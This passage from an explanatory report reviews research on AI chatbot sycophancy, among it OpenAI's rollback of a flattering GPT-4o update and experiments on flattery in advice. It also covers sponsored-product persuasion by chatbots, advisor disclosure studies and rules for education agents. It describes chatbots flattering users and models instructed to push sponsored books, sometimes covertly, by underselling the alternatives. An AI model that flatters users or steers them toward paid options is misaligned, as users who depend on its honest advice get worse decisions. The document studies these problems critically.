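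Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call."

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to test for flattery before future releases.

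This explanation comes from OpenAI, which presented it as an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of earlier chats, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent an explanation that made its testing look inadequate.

No advertiser or university was involved in this episode, but an operator can still gain from flattery if it brings users back. Similarly, the insurance agents in India seemed to protect a sale by going along with a client's mistaken belief. OpenAI's withdrawal of a model that its test users had liked shows that this incentive has a limit.

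### Flattery and personal conflicts

The strongest evidence that flattery does harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first compared replies from 11 models with human judgments. On average, the models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did.

That figure combines three collections of messages. The first contained general requests for advice, where people affirmed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models affirmed the writer in 51 percent of them. The third contained statements about harmful actions, such as forging a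 supervisor's signature, and the models affirmed 47 percent of them. The Decoder describes someone who left trash hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, but GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

The 49 percent is probably a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. If so, the models affirmed about 87 percent of the actions in the general requests. But Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly affirmed the action or clearly did not. For the median model, that was 885 of 3,027, so most of its replies took no clear side.

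Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to side with the participant or not to.

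| Effect of the flattering reply | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which are closest to ordinary use, where the 10 percent drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a disapproving reply from the AI, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those it had flattered.

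Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated author (a person or an AI) made a difference to these judgments. Participants trusted the reply less when told that an AI wrote it, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Many described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair, and those who saw the advisor as more objective were more strongly affected. Someone who asks a chatbot for a neutral opinion may therefore be especially susceptible to its flattery.

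The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received either approval or disapproval, so the results cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Suppose people who talked to nobody would have rated their willingness to repair a relationship at 4.5 out of 7. If a flattering chatbot lowered this to 4 and a critical one left it unchanged, the two groups would differ by half a point. They would differ by the same amount if the flattering chatbot left it unchanged and the critical one raised it to 5. Flattery would have made decisions worse only in the first case.

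### A flattering advisor that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, July 2026, revised October) included a group that did not talk to a chatbot. Each of the 1,510 American participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a fund, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Most tasks involved real money, usually a few dollars.

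Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to chat with a chatbot written to resemble ChatGPT, or to chat with a version whose instructions encouraged it to make them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

The ordinary chatbot clearly flattered participants. It tended to agree with them and praise them in all 30 tasks, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. If people took this at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent expected this.

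Instead, the two sides moved closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart, a measure of how widely choices in a task vary. The chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten of those changes were at least marginally significant. The only marginally significant widening was in a task that asked how much participants would pay for coffee.

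The estimate depends somewhat on three tasks with only two options, where anyone who changes sides necessarily narrows the gap. When the researchers used participants' stated certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

With the more flattering version, which raised supporting considerations 77 percent of the time, the narrowing almost disappeared. Participants ended up about as far apart as those who had not used a chatbot, so the extra flattery removed most of the benefit of an ordinary conversation.

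### Can users see through flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery from chatbots and correct for it. Two students choosing between Munich and Melbourne illustrate their model. On a scale from 0 (certainly Munich) to 10 (certainly Melbourne), one would choose 8 without advice and the other 2. The chatbot's information points to 5, but it shifts its answer 2 points toward each student's preference, telling the first 7 and the second 3. If both students know about the shift, they undo it and recover the 5.

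Suppose each student then settles halfway between her own view and what she takes the advice to mean. The table shows what happens if the chatbot flatters more, or if the students don't correct for the flattery.

| Chatbot's shift toward the student | Shift the student corrects for | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 8 and 2 | 6 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 6.5 and 3.5 | 3 |
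| 4 points | 2 points | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 points | None | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 points | None | 8.5 and 1.5 | 7 |

This account explains why an ordinary chatbot could narrow the gap and a more flattering one could narrow it less, since users were not prepared for the extra flattery. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, because frequent users have had more chances to learn how much a chatbot flatters.

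But the fourth row of the table shows that the gap can narrow even if nobody corrects for flattery, as long as the chatbot is less extreme than the people it advises. Frequent users may also differ from others in ways unrelated to discounting, such as asking better questions. Conlon and Schwardmann describe their analysis of the causes as exploratory, and their evidence is stronger for the broader claim that people learned something useful than for the claim that they discounted flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot mentioned more facts.

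The discounting account also fits poorly with the finding that many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called a flattering chatbot objective. The student from Dhaka would also have trouble learning how much to discount. When a teacher grades her essays, she can discover that a chatbot overpraised them, but she gets no such feedback on its advice about universities.

A narrower gap does not always mean better decisions. If a placement firm's chatbot talked every student into Melbourne, the gap between those who had leaned toward Munich and those who had leaned toward Melbourne would shrink. A chatbot's baseline skew toward one option could also shrink it. For the majority of tasks, which had no correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann could measure whether people moved closer together and felt more confident, but not whether they chose well.

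### Whether people act on the advice

Flattery can only affect a large decision if people act on what the chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people do. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. This version of GPT-4o was from May 2024, well before the flattering update.

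Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. People followed career advice somewhat less often than health advice (65 percent compared with 73). They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones, and more than 60 percent followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes.

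These rates are surprisingly high, given how few AI users in the UCAS survey trusted AI with important decisions. Part of the difference may come from the question, since "following advice" could mean updating a résumé, a much smaller step than changing careers. The participants also reported their own behavior, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

Following the advice did not make people measurably better off. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who talked about hobbies, and the two groups did not differ at the three-week follow-up. This comparison cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being that soon is also a poor measure of career advice, since someone who sensibly leaves a bad job may still be anxious about money.

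Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between how sycophantic the chatbot was overall and whether people followed its advice. When the researchers looked at separate kinds of sycophancy, they found that people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery. This is weak evidence that flattery makes advice more persuasive, because the researchers did not control how much flattery each participant received. People who are eager to act may describe their plans in a way that invites praise.

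### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Most people who use a chatbot for advice come back to it, so a study of a single conversation may miss effects that build up. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Participants had 12 conversations about personal topics, including career decisions, with a chatbot that was flattering, neutral or challenging, while another group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, so that flattery could do harm.

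Compared with the neutral group, people who used the flattering chatbot felt better after the conversations and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent just as much time with other people and had not become more certain of their views than the neutral group.

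The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory. For someone facing a large decision, the shift in where people take their problems may matter more. The student's parents and teachers are the people most likely to object to a bad plan. If she feels she has already talked it through with a chatbot, she may give them less chance to object. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single flattering conversation made participants feel more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough.

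### What the experiments agree on

The table sets the experiments side by side. In the last column, "preferred" covers ratings, intentions to return and choices between chatbots.

| Experiment | Chatbot tested | Comparison | Main result | Preferred the more flattering chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering | A disapproving chatbot | Less willing to repair a conflict | Yes |
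| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chatbot | Opposite sides moved closer | Not applicable |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More flattering | The ordinary chatbot | Opposite sides moved less close | Slightly less |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Ordinary | A chat about hobbies | Most followed the advice, with no lasting gain in well-being | Not tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering | A neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with social life | Yes |

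Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a somewhat flattering chatbot with deciding alone. A flattering chatbot can be more useful than no advice and still be worse than a franker one. On the similar question of what more flattery does, both studies found that it pushes people toward the view they started with.

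The disapproving replies may also explain some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. In a further experiment on conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattering chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologize, so the experiment does not overturn the earlier result. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval, which would shrink the difference between a neutral chatbot and a flattering one.

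The tasks also differ. A chatbot can give someone estimating a tax bill information they lack, which can help even if it comes with praise. In a quarrel, the user needs to know how the other person saw things, but the chatbot has only the user's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but sharing $3 with a stranger involves far less pride than admitting fault to a friend.

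Choosing a degree partly resembles both kinds of task. The student needs facts about fees and visas, which an ordinary chatbot could well supply, improving her decision. She also has to judge whether her grades are good enough and whether her dream of Melbourne is worth her family's savings. On those questions she has a self-image to protect, so flattery could do more harm. None of these experiments followed people through a decision this big for long enough to see how it turned out.

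### Whether users want to be flattered

The findings also seem to conflict on whether people like flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

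These results are consistent with each other if people like some flattery but not too much. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a chatbot whose validating language they had removed. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already flattered about as much as commercial ones. They suggest that existing chatbots may already be near the level of flattery users like best.

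The purpose of the conversation probably matters as well, because a person who wants a correct tax estimate has less use for feeling understood. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave objective advice.

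Operators do not appear to be making their models steadily more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance showed no upward trend after 2024. One would expect this if companies gain from keeping users comfortable but lose when the flattery becomes obvious, as it did with GPT-4o.

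The commercial gain from flattery is uncertain because these experiments measured what people said they wanted or chose within a study, not whether they stayed subscribed. If flattery does keep people subscribed, an operator has a reason not to reduce it, even when a franker chatbot would give better advice. The student might also prefer flattery while she is deciding, since a chatbot that points out problems with her plan is less pleasant to use and she can't yet tell whether those problems are real.

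## Whether disclosure protects the person advised

The student from Dhaka can't allow for a payment she doesn't know about, so the usual remedy is to tell her. Disclosure means telling the client that the advisor is paid, by whom, or how much. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Advisors have little reason to object, since they can keep taking the money.

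Suppose the placement firm adds the line "We receive payments from some universities" to its chatbot. This protects the student only if she notices the line, understands that it applies to the recommendation of Melbourne, discounts that recommendation by about the right amount, and has another source of advice. As an invented example, say 60 percent of students notice the line, 70 percent of those understand it, half of those discount correctly, and half of those have another source of advice. The line then protects 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10 percent of students, even though 60 percent notice it.

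### How much to discount

Discounting the advice is probably the hardest step, even for a client who knows the exact payment. Suppose the firm tells her that Melbourne pays it A$5,400 per student and Munich pays nothing. Under the decision rule for commissions, how much harm to her an agent will accept for that payment depends on how much he cares about her. She doesn't know how much he cares, so she can't tell how far to discount his advice.

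People also find it hard to ignore a suggestion once they have heard it. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, they saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high, or from someone who wanted them to be too low. Others read only that the source may have wanted to influence them one way or another, and others read that the number was random. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference, even though accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100.

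### Coin jars and house prices

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure, in which 147 students acted as advisors or clients. Clients saw six jars of coins for about ten seconds each, from three feet away, and earned more for guessing their values accurately. Advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more if the client guessed accurately. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the client guessed too high. In one group with this conflict, a notice in large bold type under the advice disclosed how the advisor was paid.

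Cain reports a second experiment, with 261 people, that used four Pittsburgh houses instead of jars. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Clients kept the same advisor for all four houses, and advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand. The table gives the averages.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a jar | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
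| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advice on a house | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Client's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Client's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors with a conflict of interest privately valued the jars at about $17 on average, whether or not they had to disclose it. But they exaggerated that value by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors who expect clients to discount their advice may exaggerate more to make up for it. Advisors may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

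Clients discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the increase in the advice itself. In the jar experiment, the advice rose by $4.00 and clients took off only about $2.70 more, so their guesses rose slightly instead of falling.

One weakness of the jar experiment is that people tended to undervalue the jars. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. Clients still earned less because their individual guesses were off by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 without disclosure, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. The house experiment is stronger evidence because people were better at valuing houses. Clients in that experiment discounted their advisors' advice significantly more after disclosure but still earned over a third less.

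Clients in both experiments had only one advisor. Learning the true values in the later rounds didn't noticeably help them, though a few rounds may have been too little practice. The student from Dhaka will get less feedback than they did.

### Clients who feel pressed to agree

A client who discounts advice correctly may still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this in six experiments with pairs of strangers. The client chose between two lotteries, each played by rolling a die for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Without advice, nearly everyone preferred lottery A, but the advisor won something only if the client chose lottery B. Some advisors had to disclose this in a written statement that included the words "I get nothing if you choose die A."

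Except in the experiment with a mystery prize, clients could see every prize in both lotteries, so they didn't need the advice. The table gives the percentage who chose the worse lottery.

| | Advisor did not disclose | Advisor disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 42 | 76 |
| Larger prizes, up to a $50 voucher | 30 | 75 |
| One mystery prize that only the advisor knew | 55 | 82 |
| Client decided after the advisor had left | 12 | 42 |
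| Client decided in front of the advisor | 21 | 71 |
| The same clients, after a chance to change their minds in private | 21 | 41 |

Clients trusted the advice less after a disclosure but followed it more often. They also reported feeling more uncomfortable turning the advisor down and more eager to help, as if the disclosure were a request for a favor. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) adds that clients may worry about seeming to distrust the advisor if they refuse.

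The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the advisor. In one experiment, 77 percent of clients chose the worse lottery when the advisor disclosed the conflict in person. This fell to 60 percent when clients read about the conflict in the written instructions, and to 43 percent when they also knew that the advisor was unaware they had been told. Every client received some form of disclosure, so the experiment doesn't establish that a third-party notice is better than none.

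Someone using a chatbot usually decides alone, so the pressure to be polite should be weaker than in these experiments, where a stranger hoping for a prize was present. That pressure could return if a placement firm's chatbot passes the student to a human counselor. Disclosure can also increase trust, even when nobody else is present. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

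### When disclosure has helped

Disclosure has worked better in some experiments. Sah and colleagues cite Church and Kuang (2009), in which disclosure reduced bias when clients could sanction advisors, and Koch and Schmidt (2010), in which it helped when the same advisor and client dealt with each other repeatedly and reputation mattered. Cain expects disclosure to help experienced repeat clients, such as institutional investors, who have learned how much to discount advice.

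Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that many of the positive results for disclosure apply outside the laboratory. They argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. An AI advisor that describes Melbourne's internships at length but leaves out Munich's fees hasn't lied, so its user would get no such signal.

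Competition between advisors may provide some of the protection that disclosure is meant to give. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisors had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. Reputation would give less protection to a student asking about a degree, because nobody can check that advice the way they can count the coins in a jar.

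### A chatbot that sells books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test of disclosure in an AI advisor. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalog of 5,495. A randomly selected fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

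One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that showed them five books at a time. It ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. In one chat condition, the chatbot only placed the sponsored book first. In the other three, the system prompt included an instruction to persuade people to choose that book. In one of these three, people saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label. In another, the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

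Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, toward which books. The identification score is the share of the books each participant named that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Identification score |
|---|---|---|---|
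| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7 | 14.6 | 9.5 |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly.

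The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so disclosure may have helped somewhat. Even a 15-point fall would have left the share at about 46 percent, far above the 27 percent for the chatbot that didn't persuade. The disclosed condition ran about two weeks after the undisclosed one, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment.

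Most people who received the warning and saw the labels still said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

Labels may have done so little because of how the models persuaded people. The models praised the sponsored book, but they also added caveats to the other four or described them in a flat sentence. These lukewarm descriptions predicted people's choices better than the praise did, although the researchers did not vary the descriptions experimentally. A "Sponsored" label marks only the book that the model praises, so people can't tell from it that the model is underselling the others.

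Unlike the human advisors in the coin-jar study, the models did not exaggerate more after a disclosure. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others when the sponsorship was unlabeled, and 64 more when it was labeled. They occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which could encourage the mistake that the blogger's readers made. An operator could still compensate for disclosure, as the human advisors did, if it rewrote the system prompt to recover sales lost because of the label.

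Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. Compared with the chatbot that only placed the sponsored book first, open persuasion added 34 percentage points and hidden persuasion 14. Among the persuading chatbots, people were least able to identify the promoted books when the chatbot hid its intent. They were even less able to do so with search and with the chatbot that didn't persuade, where there was less to notice.

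Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and could decide again after learning which books were sponsored. About 36 percent kept the book at first, and 32 percent did after the disclosure. Of the roughly 716 people who had first kept it, 97 switched to the cash. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had created real conviction. But the only alternative was a dollar, so the test doesn't show whether people would have chosen a different book without the persuasion.

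### What a book can show about a degree or a pension

It would be a mistake to predict from this experiment that a persuasive chatbot could send 61 percent of students to a sponsored university. Many participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, since nearly two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book, though the books cost $7.40 on average. All five books on the screen were also reasonable matches for the request, so participants lost little by following the chatbot's suggestion. A student choosing a degree has far more reason to resist. She can compare fees, talk to her parents and take months to decide, whereas the typical participant finished the whole study in about 11 minutes.

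On the other hand, she may be less able to resist, because even a large difference between Melbourne and Munich protects her only if she can see it. A reader can judge a novel from its description and a few reviews, but an applicant knows much less about how two universities would suit her.

There is little evidence on how the size of the stakes changes the effect of disclosure. When Sah and colleagues made the better lottery worth about two and a half times as much, fewer clients chose the worse one if there was no disclosure, but just as many as before chose it if there was. Even so, a $50 voucher is a far smaller stake than a degree. The researchers also cite studies of bargaining and sharing games, which have mixed results on whether larger sums change behavior.

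Time to reconsider may protect people more than high stakes do. When clients could reconsider in private, the share choosing the worse lottery after a disclosure fell from 71 to 41 percent. Someone choosing a degree or a pension usually has weeks to reconsider. But she can only reconsider the options she knows about, so the extra time helps her less if a chatbot never mentioned Munich.

The book experiment is better evidence of how a chatbot can make a label ineffective than of how many people it would steer in a major decision. But a much smaller effect would still matter for pensions. If a chatbot steers a saver into a fund that charges 1 percentage point more a year, a sum invested will be worth about a quarter less after 30 years.

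### Comparing forms of disclosure

Operators can disclose a payment in several ways, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Form | Example | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | "Some universities pay us" | A vague warning had no significant effect on students' answers to factual questions |
| Label on the option | "Sponsored" beside Melbourne | With a warning added, no significant fall in choices of sponsored books |
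| Advisor's incentive | "We earn money only if you choose Melbourne" | Worse advice in the coin-jar and house experiments; more compliance in the lottery experiments |
| Amount paid | "Melbourne pays us A$5,400 if you enroll" | Changed what Indian insurance agents recommended; effect on clients' choices not measured |
| Best unpaid alternative | Munich, with its fees, beside Melbourne | Only related designs |

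Salvi and colleagues tested the label and the warning only together, so their result doesn't show the effect of either one alone. A label also can't help when the advisor leaves an option out.

Stating the amount would at least let the student distinguish a token fee from a large commission. It would work best if she could also see that Munich pays nothing, because the difference between the payments tempts the operator. For an AI advisor, however, the amount may be a poor guide to how biased the answer is, since the size of the commission had little effect on the models' answers in the flight experiments. No published experiment appears to have tested this form of disclosure with an AI advisor.

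The experiments suggest that showing people an unpaid alternative is not enough by itself. In the book experiment, four unsponsored books appeared next to every sponsored one, and clients in most of the lottery experiments saw both sets of prizes in full. An independent opinion may help more. Sah and colleagues report that people who can easily see several opinions, each with its own disclosure, are more likely to follow the ones without a conflict of interest. They cite *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), among others.

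The student from Dhaka would then hear the case for Munich from someone who earns nothing from Melbourne, or at least see the same facts about both universities in the same format. If the placement firm's chatbot described both, it could undersell Munich, as the models undersold the unsponsored books. The firm could also pick a weak alternative to make Melbourne look good. A fixed rule for choosing the alternative, such as showing the cheapest course that meets the student's stated requirements, would prevent this.

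## Codes of practice, conflict declarations and commission bans

When an agent discloses a payment, the student from Dhaka still has to work out how much it has slanted his advice. Other remedies put the burden on the agent or the institution that pays him.

Under the decision rule for commissions, an agent whose concern for the student (λ) is 0.2 will let her lose up to A$12,000 to earn an extra A$2,400. A code or legal duty that raised λ to 0.5 would lower that limit to A$4,800. A ban on commissions from both universities would lower it to zero, however little he cared about her.

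The table lists remedies in international education, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | Who must do what | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code (London Statement) | Agents should be honest and declare conflicts | Nobody in particular | None |
| Voluntary code (UK Agent Quality Framework) | Universities that sign up should choose, train and monitor agents well | Mainly the universities | The agent may lose a contract |
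| Duty to manage agents (New Zealand) | Institutions must monitor their agents | New Zealand's qualifications authority | Loss of the right to enroll international students |
| Duty to declare conflicts (Australia, Standard 4) | Institutions must make agents declare and avoid conflicts | The institution, then its regulator | Conditions on the institution's registration, suspension or cancellation |
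| Duty to act in the student's interest (Australia, Standard 4) | Institutions must ensure that agents do so | The same | The same |
| Register (proposed in Australia) | Agents would have to register | The government | Removal from the register |
| Reporting of commissions (Australia) | Institutions must report payments on request | The education department | Infringement notices and regulatory action |
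| Ban on some commissions (Australia, US) | Institutions must not pay | Regulators | Australia: as for Standard 4. US: fines or loss of federal student aid |

Most of these rules make the institution responsible for the agent. This is practical, because many agents work abroad, where the host country's regulators have little power over them. But it also means that a university has to police the people who bring it fee-paying students.

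### Codes and legal duties

Australia, Britain, Ireland and New Zealand agreed on the London Statement in 2012. It sets out seven principles for education agents, under which they should declare conflicts of interest, especially when they charge both the student and the institution. No regulator enforces it, although Australia based its code of ethics for agents on it.

The UK Agent Quality Framework adds guidance for universities. International ACAC's *Recruitment Agents* (2025), a conference listing, attributes it to the British Universities' International Liaison Association, together with the British Council and Universities UK International. The framework began as voluntary, but in a May 2025 immigration white paper the British government said it would require every institution that sponsors student visas and uses agents to sign up. That would give the framework legal force but still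 leave universities to supervise their own agents.

New Zealand has put similar duties into law. Its code of practice for the care of tertiary and international students requires institutions to check agents' references, sign written contracts with them and monitor their conduct. An institution must end the contract of an agent who seriously or repeatedly misleads students. Only institutions that have signed the code may enroll international students, so the qualifications authority can impose a severe penalty.

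Australia's main rule on education agents is Standard 4 of its National Code, which binds every institution that teaches international students. The Australian Government Department of Education's *Standard 4* (2026) explains that institutions must ensure their agents act "ethically, honestly and in the best interest of overseas students" and declare conflicts of interest. Its examples of conflicts include an agent who charges both the student and the institution for the same service, or who has a financial stake in a private college. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits the most common conflict, which is one university paying the agent more than another.

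When an agent breaks the rules, the institution must correct the agent's conduct, such as through more training, or drop the agent. It must end the relationship immediately if the agent recruits by false or misleading means. The law behind the code also forbids institutions themselves to mislead students when recruiting them. A regulator can respond to a breach by imposing conditions on an institution's registration, suspending it or canceling it (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

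These powers work best against lies, which leave evidence. An agent who steers the student to Melbourne with true statements is much harder to catch. The Melbourne university was glad to enroll her, so it has no reason to investigate whether she should have gone to Munich, and it lacks the information to find out. The Munich university might have a reason to investigate, but may never have heard of her.

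### A register of agents

A register would let a government penalize the agent directly. *Force agents to register, international educators tell Canberra* (Times Higher Education, March 2026) reported on a study that calls for a compulsory register in Australia with government oversight and offers three versions. The consultancy Edified wrote the study for the International Education Association of Australia (IEAA), an industry body.

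In the simplest version, the government could remove agents who break the rules, and institutions would sign a code of ethics and complete basic training. The second version would make the register searchable and require agents to renew every two years and the sector to report misconduct. The third would publish each agent's status, monitor compliance, and also list individual counselors and "sub-agents", who find students for a larger agency.

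The study is at least as critical of enforcement as of the rules. It finds enforcement "uneven" and recommends routine visits to institutions, closer monitoring and more feedback from students. It also concludes that existing rules and new visa requirements would be the best way to deal with poaching, the recruitment of students already enrolled elsewhere.

The industry has an interest in designing its own supervision. The trade publication The PIE News quotes the study as saying there is "no time to waste" in proposing a sector-led solution. But Jonathan Chew, a vice president of the IEAA who works for the education company Navitas, said the study is not meant to speed up regulation. The government has not committed to a register. Martin (2026), in *AIECA backs mandatory agent accreditation as Hill signals regulatory rethink*, reported in November that Julian Hill, the assistant minister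 for international education, was open to reform but not to a costly licensing scheme. The industry group AIECA supports compulsory accreditation with government backing.

A register is a good way to exclude agents who forge documents or repeatedly lie. It would do less to prevent ordinary steering, because an agent could register, pass the training and still recommend whichever university pays more.

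### Reporting commissions to the government

In November 2025, Australia's parliament gave the education department the power to collect information about commissions. According to its *Changes to requirements around education agents and commissions*, the department can ask an institution how much it paid each agent, what gifts or other benefits it gave, and how many students each agent recruited. An institution that answers late, incompletely or falsely may face a penalty.

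This should help regulators find agents with unusually high pay, but totals don't show how the pay is structured. If a college reports A$500,000 for 100 students, the regulator can calculate an average of A$5,000. It can't tell whether the college paid A$5,000 for every student, or A$3,000 per student plus a A$200,000 bonus for reaching the hundredth, which would distort advice much more.

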